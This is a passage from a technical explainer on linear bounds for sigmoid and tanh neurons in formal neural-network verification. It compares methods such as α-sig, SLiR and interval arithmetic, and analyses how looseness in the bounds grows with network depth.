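A gradient search over slopes is simplest when a formula gives the intercept directly. Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024), in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*, derive one for the sigmoid. They write a line as αx + β and ask where a tangent of slope α touches the curve. The slope of the sigmoid at x is

σ′(x) = 1 / (2·cosh(x) + 2)

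where cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2. Setting this equal to α gives cosh(x) = 1/(2α) − 1. Two points satisfy the equation, one on each side of zero. The upper line touches at the positive one, d = cosh⁻¹(1/(2α) − 1), so its intercept is

β = σ(d) − α·d

The lower line touches σ at x = −d and has intercept σ(−d) + α·d. For example, a slope of α = 0.2 gives d = 0.962 and the upper line 0.2x + 0.531.

For tanh, a tangent of slope m touches at ±artanh √(1 − m), as in DeepCert's recipe, so the upper line has the intercept

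b(m) = √(1 − m) − m·artanh √(1 − m)

and the lower line has −b(m).

These formulas describe tangents to the whole curve and take no account of the interval, so the limits on the slope are essential for soundness. On [−1, 2], a slope of 0.9 gives the tangent 0.9z + 0.022. At z = −1 its height is −0.878, while tanh is −0.762, so it is not an upper line. Chevalier and colleagues therefore compute the steepest permitted slope for each neuron before the search begins. They replace the sigmoid near a trial point with a parabola, solve for the tangent through the endpoint with the quadratic formula, and repeat from the new point. (Their test for whether the chord is the upper line prints the endpoints x where it needs the values σ(x).)

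The formula also does not cover the chord, so a program has to handle that case separately. On [−3, 0.5], the upper line for tanh should be the chord, 0.416z + 0.254. Putting the chord's slope into b(m) gives 0.416z + 0.345, the parallel line that touches tanh at z = 1.006, outside the interval. This line is a sound bound but higher than necessary.

A neuron's coefficient in back-substitution can also change sign during the search, so a bound that used the neuron's upper line must now use its lower one. Chevalier and colleagues recompute the signs at every step, working from the output back to the input, and use them to choose the formula.

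They compared their method, α-sig, with α-CROWN on random sigmoid networks with four hidden layers. Each input ranged over [−1, 1], the task was to bound the sum of the outputs from below, and both methods took 300 gradient steps. The average times were:

| Neurons per layer | α-CROWN | α-sig | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.4 s | 0.10 s | 360 |
| 50 | 38.3 s | 0.17 s | 223 |
| 100 | 37.9 s | 0.40 s | 95 |
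| 500 | 53.4 s | 2.65 s | 20 |
| 1,000 | 82.9 s | 9.98 s | 8.3 |

α-CROWN took about the same time with 5 neurons per layer as with 100, so the largest speedups mostly reflect overhead that does not depend on the size of the network. The speedup of 8.3 is more informative about large networks. But the two methods also did different amounts of work, since α-sig took its pre-activation intervals from plain interval arithmetic.

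The wider intervals made α-sig somewhat less accurate. On networks with large random weights, its bounds were better than α-CROWN's whenever there were at least 50 neurons per layer, but by no more than 1.3%. On smaller networks, they ranged from 33% worse to 28% better. With smaller weights, α-CROWN's bounds were clearly better on small networks, by up to 32%. Chevalier and colleagues attribute this to α-CROWN's better intervals and acknowledge that the benefit of their own lines "hinges on having good primal bounds", meaning pre-activation intervals. They note that the lines become horizontal when an interval is unbounded, leaving nothing to tune.

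The large networks in this test were close to that extreme. Their weights had a standard deviation of 2.5, so their average magnitude was about 2. If each of 1,000 sigmoid outputs can vary over most of the range from 0 to 1, interval arithmetic gives the next layer intervals nearly 2,000 wide. Almost any sound line on such an interval is practically flat, which may explain why the two methods differed so little. The test included no trained networks, so it doesn't show how much the formula would help on a real classifier.

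### Setting the offset from the interval

SLiR, short for Shifting-based Linear Relaxations, is Kern and colleagues' method for constructing tunable lines for almost any activation function. It starts with a slope m and shifts the line mx up just far enough to clear the curve f on the interval. The required offset is

b(m) = the maximum of f(x) − mx over [l, u]

Let b(m) be the maximum of f(x) − mx over the input interval. Then mx + b(m) is an upper line for f on that interval, for any slope m. Using the minimum instead gives a lower line.

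To find the maximum, the program does not need to search the whole interval. A differentiable function reaches its maximum on an interval either at an endpoint or at an interior point where its derivative is zero. The derivative of f(x) − mx is f′(x) − m, so the only candidates are l, u and the points where f′(x) = m. For tanh with m between 0 and 1, those points are

x = artanh(±√(1 − m))

The main text of the paper mistakenly prints "arctan" here, but the appendix correctly uses the inverse of tanh. For m = 0.5, the correct formula gives ±0.881, while arctan gives ±0.615. A program that used the wrong points would compute too small an offset, and its line would cut through the curve.

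Take the interval [−1, 2] and the slope 0.5. There are four candidates:

| x | tanh(x) | tanh(x) − 0.5x |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.762 | −0.262 |
| −0.881 | −0.707 | −0.266 |
| 0.881 | 0.707 | 0.266 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −0.036 |

The largest value is 0.266 and the smallest is −0.266, so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.266 and the lower line is 0.5z − 0.266. In practice, the offsets are rounded outwards.

The chord needs no special treatment. On [−3, 0.5], the chord has slope m = 0.416, and tanh has the same slope at ±1.006. The program discards the positive point because it is outside the interval. Among the remaining points, tanh(x) − mx is largest at the two endpoints, where it equals 0.254, so the resulting line is the chord itself.

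Some functions have no formula for the points where f′(x) = m. For these, SLiR encloses the curve between two chains of straight segments before the search begins, then finds each offset by checking the ends of the segments. This requires only a bound on how steep the function can be, so new functions are easy to add. Kern and colleagues needed 154 lines of code for a set of activation functions that takes 1,340 lines in α-CROWN.

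### Why the slopes are still confined

Every slope in SLiR gives a sound bound, but many give a looser bound than necessary. On [−1, 2], an upper line with slope 0.9 gets an offset of 0.138, because it has to stay at or above tanh at the left endpoint. The limiting tangent, 0.816z + 0.055, passes through the same point and is less steep, so it is lower everywhere to the right. At z = 2, the first line reaches 1.94 and the tangent reaches 1.69. Similarly, any upper line flatter than the tangent at z = 2 has to stay at or above tanh at that endpoint, so the tangent is lower everywhere to the left.

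Kern and colleagues prove this for activation functions in general. The upper boundary of the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the curve, has a steepest and a flattest slope. If an upper line's slope is outside this range, a line with the nearer of the two slopes is tighter over the whole interval, except perhaps at one endpoint. They therefore restrict upper lines to the slopes of the upper boundary and lower lines to those of the lower boundary. For tanh, these are the ranges in the table above. The program estimates them from points sampled along the curve. A sampling error can exclude a useful slope or admit one that gives a needlessly loose line, but it cannot make a line unsound, because the line's offset does not depend on the sampling.

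They conclude that the restriction does not reduce the quality of the available lines. This is true of one neuron on its interval, but *Fastened CROWN* suggests that a wider choice could sometimes improve the final bound. Back-substitution does not force a pre-activation to stay inside its proven interval. If the final bound uses different lines from those that produced the interval, its worst case may put the pre-activation slightly outside. Left of −1, the line of slope 0.9 is lower than the limiting tangent.

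The restriction does make the search more stable. Slopes also need to move on a suitable scale, since a step of 0.01 is small on [−1, 2] but longer than the whole range of upper slopes on [3, 4]. SLiR therefore tunes an unrestricted number θ for each line and computes the slope as

m = m_min + (m_max − m_min)·σ(θ)

where m_min and m_max are the ends of the range. The sigmoid keeps the slope inside the range, so the program never has to move it back.

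Kern and colleagues tested both measures on six convolutional MNIST networks, each with a different activation function, none of them tanh. Out of 600 cases, the full method verified 333 before tuning and 360 after. It verified 346 when it tuned the slopes directly instead of through θ, and 340 when it allowed every slope that the curve takes on the interval.

### Results on a tanh network

For functions with exact formulas, Kern and colleagues used three MNIST networks with six layers of 500 neurons. They tested 100 images at ε = 8/255, or about 0.031, and took 20 gradient steps for each lower and each upper output bound. The times below are totals for all the images, on four processor cores:

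| Network | Method | Verified before tuning | Verified after tuning | Time before tuning | Time after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | α-CROWN | 10 | 20 | 18.5 s | 3,579 s |
| Tanh | SLiR, exact | 16 | 21 | 201 s | 4,953 s |
| Sigmoid | α-CROWN | 27 | 33 | 16.3 s | 3,185 s |
| Sigmoid | SLiR, exact | 29 | 33 | 205 s | 4,966 s |
| ELU | SLiR, exact | 62 | 64 | 200 s | 4,730 s |

On the tanh network, tuning doubled the number of images that α-CROWN verified but took almost 200 times as long. SLiR started with an advantage because it first takes 100 gradient steps per neuron to minimize the area between the two lines. In one example in the paper, α-CROWN's starting lines around tanh enclose an area of 7.48 and SLiR's enclose 4.54. Most of this advantage disappeared with tuning, and the final difference of one image is too small to favour either method. This is unsurprising because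 both methods can use much the same chords and tangents for tanh.

SLiR's version with chains of segments verified the same 16 and 21 images on the tanh network, but with tuning it took 11,364 seconds, more than twice as long as the exact version. On the sigmoid network it verified 31 images after tuning, compared with 33 for the exact version. The exact formula is therefore worth using where one exists.

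SLiR's large gains are on functions that other tools handle poorly. According to its abstract, SLiR verifies up to 7.8 times as many properties as earlier methods. That figure matches the MNIST result for LiSHT, the function x·tanh(x), where SLiR verified 86 images, the best earlier tool in the comparison verified 11, and α-CROWN verified 9.

The table's ranking, with ELU easiest to verify and tanh hardest, may reflect differences in training as well as in the activation functions. ELU equals x for positive x and eˣ − 1 otherwise. It should help a verifier that ELU is convex, so the chord is always the upper line, and that it is exactly linear to the right of zero. But Kern and colleagues trained the ELU network themselves, while the tanh and sigmoid networks came from an existing benchmark collection. Differences in training can change the size of the weights and the number of images on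 which a network is robust at all. The paper gives no PGD results for these three networks, so many of the 79 unproved images on the tanh network could have counterexamples.

Sigmoid is only a rescaled tanh, so the shape of the curves cannot explain the gap between 21 and 33 verified images for the two activations. The gap must come from the weights that training produced, including their scale.

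## How does a loose bound in an early layer loosen the later ones?

A verifier needs a pre-activation interval before it can draw the two lines around a neuron's tanh curve. Beyond the first layer, that interval usually comes from the lines in earlier layers, so looseness spreads in a loop:

1. A neuron's proven interval is wider than the range of values its pre-activation actually takes.
2. The two lines have to enclose tanh over the whole interval, which forces them further apart than the true range would.
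3. The next layer's weighted sums add up these gaps, so the next layer's intervals widen.
4. The wider intervals force the next lines apart, and so on up to the margin.

Salman and colleagues list this recursion among the likely reasons why relaxation-based verifiers fail to prove true properties. Each round of bounding leaves some gap, and a loose bound in an early layer makes the later ones looser. They expect the problem to be worst in very deep networks and recurrent ones. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (2018) computes its final bound differently, by optimizing over dual variables, but the quality of that bound also "depends crucially" on the bounds for the intermediate neurons.

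The loop can also tighten the bounds. *Fastened CROWN* proves that tighter lines never loosen the next layer's bounds if the network meets a condition called self-consistency. Under this condition, back-substitution gives the same bound as the corresponding linear program.

### How the gap depends on the interval's width

As noted in the comparison with ReLU, the gap between the chord and the tangent parallel to it is at most Mw²/8 on an interval [l, u] of width w on one side of zero. Here M is the largest absolute value of the second derivative. This limit follows from the standard error formula for linear interpolation, by which every z in the interval has some point ξ in the interval for which

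tanh(z) − chord(z) = ½·tanh″(ξ)·(z − l)(z − u)

The limit follows because the product (z − l)(u − z) is largest at the midpoint, where it equals w²/4. With t = tanh(z), the absolute value of the second derivative is 2|t|(1 − t²), which peaks at t = ±1/√3, or z ≈ ±0.66. So M is at most 4/(3√3), or about 0.77.

Halving the width of a narrow interval cuts the gap to about a quarter. For intervals centred at 0.66, the gap is 0.089 at width 1, 0.024 at width 0.5 and 0.006 at width 0.25.

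Close to zero, the gap shrinks even faster because tanh has no curvature at zero. On an interval that contains zero, the second derivative is at most 2w in absolute value, so the error is of third order in w. For the interval [−r, r] with small r, we can approximate tanh(z) by z − z³/3. The limiting upper tangent then touches the curve at r/2 and has intercept r³/12. The two limiting tangents are therefore r³/6 = w³/48 apart, and halving the interval cuts the gap by a factor of about eight.

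On wide intervals, tanh flattens out and the gap grows much more slowly:

| Interval | Gap between the limiting tangents | Upper tangent at the right endpoint | tanh at the right endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−0.25, 0.25] | 0.0025 | 0.247 | 0.245 |
| [−0.5, 0.5] | 0.0185 | 0.481 | 0.462 |
| [−1, 1] | 0.109 | 0.871 | 0.762 |
| [−2, 2] | 0.398 | 1.362 | 0.964 |
| [−4, 4] | 0.825 | 1.824 | 0.999 |
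| [−10, 10] | 1.314 | 2.314 | 1.000 |

Doubling the width of the first interval multiplies the gap by more than seven, while doubling the width of [−2, 2] only about doubles it. The gap approaches 2 as the interval grows. Tightening an interval therefore helps most when the interval is already fairly narrow.

The constant depends on how the lines are chosen. DeepZ, by Singh and colleagues, gives both lines the smaller endpoint slope λ, so the gap between them is tanh(u) − tanh(l) − λw = (k − λ)w, where k is the slope of the chord. Since the slope of tanh changes by at most M per unit of z, its average k exceeds λ by at most Mw/2, and the gap can reach about Mw²/2. That is four times the limit for a chord and its parallel tangent. On [0.5, 1], for example, DeepZ's lines are 0.089 apart, compared with 0.023 for the chord and tangent. The advantage of DeepZ's lines is that they stay within the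 neuron's output range.

### A recurrence for the excess width

Suppose the two lines around each neuron j are parallel, with slope mⱼ and gap gⱼ. Back-substitution expresses the neuron's pre-activation as a linear formula in the input plus an unknown error. Let Lⱼ be the width of the formula's range over the input box, and Eⱼ the width of the band that contains the error. The proven interval for the pre-activation then has width Lⱼ + Eⱼ. Each end lies at most Eⱼ beyond the true range, so the interval is too wide by at most 2Eⱼ.

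For neuron i in the next layer, the error band has width

E′ᵢ ≤ Σⱼ |Wᵢⱼ|·(mⱼEⱼ + gⱼ)

The term mⱼEⱼ is old error that passes through the sloped lines, and gⱼ is new error from the lines themselves. The old error also affects the new error, because gⱼ depends on the interval's width, Lⱼ + Eⱼ. In the first layer Eⱼ is zero, because the pre-activation is exactly linear in the input. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) proves a result of this kind for any activation function bounded by parallel lines. The result limits how far the computed output box can exceed the tightest possible one, in terms of the gaps in each layer.

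We can see when the excess grows by giving all neurons in a layer the same values. Let S be the sum of the absolute weights into each neuron. The recurrence becomes

E′ = S·(mE + g)

so the excess grows whenever S(m + g/E) is greater than 1. If the intervals are narrow, the gaps are negligible and the product Sm decides. With m = 0.8 and S = 1.5, an error from an early layer grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, or about fivefold over nine layers. With S = 1, only 13% of it remains after nine layers, although each layer still adds a gap of its own.

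Suppose an early bound loosens slightly and E rises by δ. If the slopes stay fixed, E′ rises by about S(m + g′)δ, where g′ is the rate at which the gap grows with width. When the input interval lies on one side of zero, g′ is at most about Mw/4, or 0.19w. At width 1 around z = 0.66, m is about 0.66 and g′ is about 0.16, so the growing gap makes the rise in E′ about a quarter larger than it would be from the slope alone.

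The excess in the second layer comes entirely from the first layer's gaps. Halving the input box halves the first layer's intervals, which divides this excess by about four, or by up to eight for neurons whose intervals are centred on zero. The recurrence gives a worst case. Back-substitution adds coefficients before taking absolute values, so errors that reach a neuron by several routes can partly cancel.

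### Treating neurons as independent

Unlike linear bounds, interval arithmetic uses no sloped lines, and it loses precision only by treating neurons that share an input as if they varied independently.

Linear networks isolate this loss, since without activation functions there are no lines to be loose. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare the exact output range of such a network with the one from interval arithmetic. For two layers and an input box of radius ε, the two half-widths are

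|W₂W₁|·ε  and  |W₂|·|W₁|·ε

where the bars make every entry of a matrix positive and ε stands for a vector with that value in every entry. The exact formula multiplies the matrices first, so that terms of opposite sign can cancel. Interval arithmetic removes the signs first. In the toy network, z₁ − z₂ equals 2x₂ and ranges over [−1, 1], but interval arithmetic gives [−2, 2] because it also counts the two contributions of x₁ that cancel.

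The two formulas agree exactly when, for every input and output, the nonzero products of weights along the routes between them all have the same sign. Random weights almost never satisfy this. For a linear network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons and random Gaussian weights, Mao and colleagues calculate that the exact range is on average only 5.6% as wide as the computed one. The looseness compounds with depth. For a linear network with ten layers and at least 500 neurons in each hidden layer, they calculate that the ratio is below one millionth. These figures are for untrained networks, and training can change them greatly.

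The computed range can grow even when the true set doesn't. If we rotate the square [−1, 1]² by 45°, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. Rotating that box by another 45° and enclosing it again gives [−2, 2]², although the original square, now turned by 90°, still covers only [−1, 1]². Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, call this the wrapping effect, a term from the numerical solution of differential equations. They show that a random rotation in n dimensions widens the box by a factor of about √(2n/π), which is about 8 for n = 100, and that with interval arithmetic this widening repeats in every layer.

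Interval arithmetic loses nothing in a chain of single neurons, however deep. If each layer contains one tanh neuron, its pre-activation is a·tanh(z) + b, where z is the previous pre-activation. This function is monotonic, so the ends of one interval map exactly to the ends of the next. Linear bounds are looser here. For x in [−1, 1], the limiting upper tangent reaches 0.871 at x = 1. If the next pre-activation is tanh(x), back-substitution with the limiting tangents gives [−0.871, 0.871], while interval arithmetic gives the true range, [−0.762, 0.762].

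Interval arithmetic can lose precision even with a single input, if that input feeds more than one neuron. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, give a small one-input ReLU network that is robust but that interval arithmetic cannot prove robust. The precision is lost in the second weighted sum, which combines values computed from the same input. They also prove that no ReLU network can classify a certain set of three points on a line so that interval arithmetic can prove every robustness property one could ask for.

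*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the looseness of back-substitution differently, into geometric loss and functional loss. Geometric loss comes from replacing the set of pre-activations that can occur together with a larger, simpler set, usually a box. Functional loss comes from restricting the linear bounds, so that they miss the best bound available on that larger set. In the toy network, the pairs (z₁, z₂) that actually occur fill the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1, which has half the area of the box [−1, 1]², but the lines around the two curves have to be valid on the whole box.

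The paper treats only ReLU networks and focuses on perturbations of limited Euclidean length, but its definitions also apply to tanh. Chiu and colleagues show that α-CROWN has no functional loss for ReLU, because some choice of slopes always reaches the exact minimum over the box. Tanh also has no functional loss if the verifier can use horizontal lines at tanh(l) and tanh(u). This guarantee is weak because the minimum over the box is the interval arithmetic bound, which was too loose to prove the toy network robust. Lines with no functional loss can still be far from the curve at the inputs that matter.

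### An example with cancellation

The following network has a single input x in [−1, 1]. Its first layer has two tanh neurons, with pre-activations x and x/2, and the second layer's pre-activations depend on the difference

z = 2·tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x/2)

Both tanh terms increase with x, and z subtracts one from the other, so they largely cancel. The true value of z increases from −0.599 to 0.599. For the upper bound, interval arithmetic combines the largest value of tanh(x) with the smallest value of tanh(x/2), which cannot occur at the same x. It does the reverse for the lower bound and gets [−2.447, 2.447], which is about four times as wide as the true range.

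Back-substitution keeps most of the cancellation. With the limiting tangents, the upper bound on z is 0.690x + 0.128, which is at most 0.817. At x = 1 the lower line for tanh(x/2) is exact, but the upper line for tanh(x) is too high by the full gap of 0.109. The weight of 2 doubles this error to 0.218, which is the entire excess in the upper bound on z.

Let the second layer also have two tanh neurons, with pre-activations z and z/2, and let the same weights follow:

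z′ = 2·tanh(z) − 2·tanh(z/2)

A verifier can now get the second layer's intervals by either method before it bounds z′. Every range is symmetric about zero, so the table gives only the half-widths:

| Method | z, for x in [−1, 1] | z′, for x in [−1, 1] | z, for x in [−0.5, 0.5] | z′, for x in [−0.5, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True range | 0.599 | 0.491 | 0.434 | 0.390 |
| Back-substitution for z and z′ | 0.817 | 0.708 | 0.471 | 0.447 |
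| Interval arithmetic for z, back-substitution for z′ | 2.447 | 0.900 | 1.414 | 0.517 |
| Interval arithmetic for z and z′ | 2.447 | 3.652 | 1.414 | 2.994 |

The two middle rows show the loop. They use the same first-layer lines and the same final pass back to the input, and differ only in the interval on which the verifier builds the second layer's lines. For x in [−1, 1], the wider interval increases the gap around tanh(z) from 0.068 to 0.518 and raises the bound on z′ from 0.708 to 0.900.

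Better lines cannot make up for the wide interval. With the first layer's lines fixed, no valid lines on [−2.447, 2.447] bring the bound on z′ below 0.900, while the best lines on [−0.817, 0.817] bring it down to 0.573. Any line that is valid on the wide interval is also valid on the narrow one, so widening an interval never adds valid lines. A fixed rule for choosing lines may still give a tighter bound on the wide interval by luck. When bounding tanh(z) alone, for example, the limiting upper tangent gives 0.675 for the wide interval and 0.741 for the narrow one, because the wide interval's flatter tangent touches the curve near the worst value of z.

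When the verifier uses back-substitution throughout, the error band of z is 0.255 wide. The recurrence limits the width of the band for z′ to at most 0.844, but the actual width is only 0.353, because tanh(z) and tanh(z/2) share the same error in z and enter z′ with opposite signs, so their errors partly cancel.

Halving the input range helps back-substitution much more than interval arithmetic. With back-substitution, the excess in the bound on z falls from 0.218 to 0.037, a factor of about six, as we would expect for intervals centred on zero that are not very narrow. The excess at z′ falls from 0.217 to 0.057. With interval arithmetic throughout, the excess at z falls only by about half, from 1.85 to 0.98, and the excess at z′ falls by less than a fifth, from 3.16 to 2.60. By then the intervals are so wide that tanh is close to its limits for both input ranges.

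### How far saturation limits the damage

Since every tanh output is between −1 and 1, errors cannot grow without limit. In the example, interval arithmetic can never give z′ a half-width above 4, the sum of the absolute weights, however loose the bounds on z are. If we repeat the same pair of neurons for further layers, the half-width rises from 3.65 to 3.90, then to 3.92, and stays almost constant after that.

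ReLU has no such ceiling. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang et al., 2021) calculates how interval widths grow in an untrained ReLU network. With n inputs per neuron, each layer multiplies the expected width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. With one widely used initialization, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. The factor of one half comes from ReLU, which passes on half of an interval's width on average. For tanh we can replace it with the slope of the chord, which is close to 1 for narrow intervals around zero. With the same initialization and 100 inputs, such intervals would grow about fivefold per layer, but a typical interval could never become wider than 10, twice the sum of the absolute weights.

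This ceiling keeps the bounds finite but doesn't make them useful. Tanh maps the interval [−4, 4] to almost its whole output range, so such a bound barely restricts the next layer's inputs. Saturation helps more when the whole interval is on one side of zero. Suppose a neuron's true pre-activation range is [2, 4] and the proven interval is [1.5, 5]. The proven interval is too wide by 1.5, but the output range it implies is too wide by only 0.06.

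Linear upper bounds can also rise above 1, the upper limit of tanh, because a straight line cannot level off with the curve. The upper tangent in the first table is already above 1 at the right end of [−2, 2], and its height at the right end approaches 3 as the interval widens. Back-substitution can therefore give the next layer wider intervals than interval arithmetic does.

*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) examines a similar problem in networks trained with interval arithmetic, where CROWN's bounds are sometimes looser than those from interval arithmetic. This happens because CROWN's adaptive lower line for ReLU isn't always tighter than the horizontal line that interval arithmetic implicitly uses. If every line is at least as tight as the horizontal one over the whole interval, back-substitution is guaranteed to give bounds at least as tight as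 those from interval arithmetic. For tanh, the lines used by NeWise and DeepPoly meet this condition, but CROWN's limiting tangents do not.

Another safeguard is to bound each neuron with both back-substitution and interval arithmetic, then keep the intersection of the two intervals. Tang includes this step in a general algorithm, so that back-substitution can never make an interval wider than interval arithmetic alone would. For a neuron with pre-activation 2·tanh(x), where x ranges over [−2, 2], back-substitution with the limiting tangents gives [−2.72, 2.72], while interval arithmetic gives the exact range, [−1.93, 1.93]. Using the narrower interval reduces the gap between the limiting tangents around this neuron's own tanh from 0.585 to 0.378.

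Intersection helps when intervals are wide and the neurons feeding a sum can reach their extremes together, as they do in a chain. It doesn't tighten the interval for z in the cancellation example, because the interval from back-substitution already lies well inside the one from interval arithmetic. It also can't remove the overshoot from the final pass, because the smaller of a sloped line and the constant 1 is a bent line, and back-substitution works only with straight ones.

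## How much does depth cost in measured networks?

Looseness in the bounds can accumulate over more layers in a deeper network. But the deeper network is also trained separately, so its weights, accuracy and true robustness may all differ from those of the shallower one. Most published figures therefore mix the effect of depth on the bounds with the effects of training. Tracking the intervals through a single network, one layer at a time, comes closest to observing the effect of depth directly.

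### Intervals traced layer by layer

Zhang and colleagues did this in the paper that introduced NeWise, for two sigmoid networks with five hidden layers each. They bounded both networks with VeriNet's lines and with DeepCert's, and compared the two intervals for every neuron. Their main measure was the relative difference in width:

(VeriNet's width − DeepCert's width) / DeepCert's width

On the first network, where VeriNet certifies the larger radius, most of VeriNet's intervals were narrower than DeepCert's in every layer but one, and the differences at the ends of the intervals grew towards the output. On the second network, where DeepCert certifies the larger radius, VeriNet's intervals became the wider ones, layer by layer. (The paper also plots ratios for the two ends of each interval. As printed, these divide by an endpoint, which can be negative and reverse the sign, so the width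 is the safer measure.)

We would expect this pattern if small differences between lines accumulate through the intervals, but it is only a correlation observed on two networks. Well-suited lines narrow the intervals and also directly tighten the final pass back to the input, and we can't separate the two effects from the plots. The differences were also small, with the two tools' average radii always within about 3% of each other. Because the trace compares two tools at the same depth, it doesn't measure how much looseness an extra layer adds.

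The paper's results for networks with non-negative weights come closer to such a figure. In these networks, NeWise's lines give every neuron its exact range, so the gap between its radius and another method's shows how much the other method's looser lines shrink the radius. The table gives the percentage by which NeWise's average radius exceeds DeepCert's, for networks with 100 neurons per hidden layer. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of clothing pictures.

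| Dataset and activation | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers | 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, sigmoid | – | 15% | – | 28% | – | – |
| MNIST, tanh | – | 16% | – | 173% | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, sigmoid | 22% | 24% | 65% | – | – | – |
| Fashion-MNIST, tanh | 20% | 34% | – | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, sigmoid | – | – | 15% | 20% | 27% | 49% |
| CIFAR-10, tanh | – | 57% | 111% | 55% | – | – |

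In five of the six rows, DeepCert's shortfall grows as the networks get deeper. The exception is tanh on CIFAR-10, where the shortfall peaks at four layers.

On the CIFAR-10 sigmoid networks, DeepCert's average certified radius rose from 0.0140 with four layers to 0.0211 with nine. The deepest network therefore has the largest radius, even though it is also the one on which DeepCert loses the largest share. Radii are just as hard to compare across depths for sigmoid networks with ordinary weights. On MNIST, VeriNet's average radius fell from 0.0087 for three layers of 100 neurons to 0.0062 for five, but it was 0.0776 for six layers of 500 neurons, about nine times the three-layer figure. Zhang and colleagues took these networks from public collections, and differences in training are the most likely explanation for a jump of that size.

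### Reading a certified count

Many experiments fix ε and count the images the verifier proves robust. The true number of robust images lies between this count and the number that PGD fails to break. A wide gap can mean that the verifier is loose, that the attack misses counterexamples, or both.

Salman and colleagues could narrow this down for some small ReLU networks, because they also ran an exact mixed-integer solver with a time limit of one hour. They report the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network either mislabels already or mislabels after some permitted perturbation. For errors the roles are reversed, so the attack gives the lower limit and the verifier the upper one. These networks classify MNIST digits and have two hidden layers of 100 neurons:

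| Training | ε | Lower limit from PGD | Exact solver | Upper limit from fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 10.1% | 10.2% to 13.5% | 35.1% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3% to 34.4% | 71.3% |
| With the verifier's own bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 18.3% |

Where the solver ran out of time on some images, its result is a range. On the normally trained network, the results from the attack and the linear bounds differ by 25 percentage points. The exact solver's results show that the attack's figure was close to the true value and that the verifier's looseness accounts for more than 21 of those points.

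The last two rows have the same architecture and the same ε. The linear bounds overstate the error by at least 37 points on the network trained on adversarial examples, and by about 4 points on the one trained with the verifier's bounds. Training alone can therefore change the looseness by a factor of nine or more at a fixed depth, which is a good reason to be cautious about comparing separately trained networks.

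Comparing the two limits can also expose errors, because a sound verifier cannot prove more images than the attack leaves unbroken. For a sigmoid network with nine layers of 100 neurons, a 2022 paper by Haoze Wu and colleagues reported proofs for 96 of 100 images, but Shi and colleagues found that PGD leaves at most 92 provable. If both teams tested the same images on the same network at the same ε, at least four images have both a supposed proof and a counterexample. Shi and colleagues say the result is probably not fully valid and note that a later study of verifier soundness reported the same problem.

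A verifier can be unsound even if the number of images it proves robust stays below the attack's limit. For example, it could report 60 images as proven, including five that PGD breaks, and still be well below the limit. Catching this error requires comparing the results image by image.

### Six layers against nine

The cleanest depth comparison for tanh comes from the MNIST experiments by Shi and colleagues, who tested two tanh networks with 100 neurons per layer at ε = 0.006 and two sigmoid networks of the same shapes at ε = 0.015. They did not filter the images in advance. PRIMA, one of the verifiers, bounds groups of neurons jointly, and VeriNet can also split neurons.

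| Verifier | Tanh, 6 layers | Tanh, 9 layers | Sigmoid, 6 layers | Sigmoid, 9 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without branching | 65 | 58 | 62 | 62 |
| PRIMA | 61 | 52 | 53 | 56 |
| VeriNet | 31 | 16 | 65 | 56 |
| Upper limit from PGD | 94 | 96 | 93 | 92 |

α,β-CROWN proves seven fewer images robust when the tanh network has three more layers. The attack's upper bound on the number of robust images rises by two, so the number of undecided images grows from 29 to 38. On the sigmoid networks, the number of proofs does not change. With 100 images, each count has a sampling error of about five, so a difference of seven is weak evidence that depth reduces the number of proofs.

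The effect of depth also depends on the verifier. VeriNet and DeepPoly complete about half as many proofs on the nine-layer tanh network as on the six-layer one, while plain CROWN completes more than twice as many. All three were tested on the same images, so whether nine layers are harder to verify than six can depend on the choice of bounding lines.

### Four layers against six

Shi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results change much more with depth, but in opposite directions for tanh and sigmoid networks. They trained these networks themselves, on adversarial examples, and tested them at ε = 1/255. Without branching, α,β-CROWN verified 25 of 100 images for a tanh network with four layers of 100 neurons and only 6 for one with six layers. For sigmoid networks of the same two shapes, the count rose from 28 to 43.

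Among the four-layer sigmoid networks, the count also fell as width increased, from 28 with 100 neurons per layer to 16 with 500.

The 100 images are different for each network because Shi and colleagues selected them by difficulty. They removed every image that plain CROWN could prove robust or that PGD could break, then kept the first 100 that remained. The counts therefore describe each network's hard cases. Because PGD failed on all 100 images, it gives no useful upper limit on how many are robust. All of them may be robust, or far fewer, and the proportion may differ between networks.

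This selection could even reverse the ranking. Suppose that, among the images PGD cannot break, plain CROWN proves 20% for the four-layer tanh network and 50% for the six-layer one. (These two percentages are invented, as the paper doesn't report how many images it removed.) Applying the measured rates of 25% and 6% to the remainder gives totals of

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 40%  and  0.50 + 0.50 × 0.06 = 53%

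so the deeper network would come out ahead.

One result in the paper suggests that such effects are real. For the four-layer sigmoid shape with 100 neurons per layer, the count rises from 28 at ε = 1/255 to 33 at ε = 2/255. A proof for the larger box also covers the smaller one, so the count should not rise if the network and images stay the same. The images, the network or both must have changed.

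The drop from 25 to 6 is too large to come from chance in drawing the 100 images, but each shape has only one trained network, and another training run might have given quite different numbers. Comparing tanh with sigmoid is harder still, because Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.01 for the tanh networks and 0.05 for the sigmoid ones.

### Holding the task or the weights fixed

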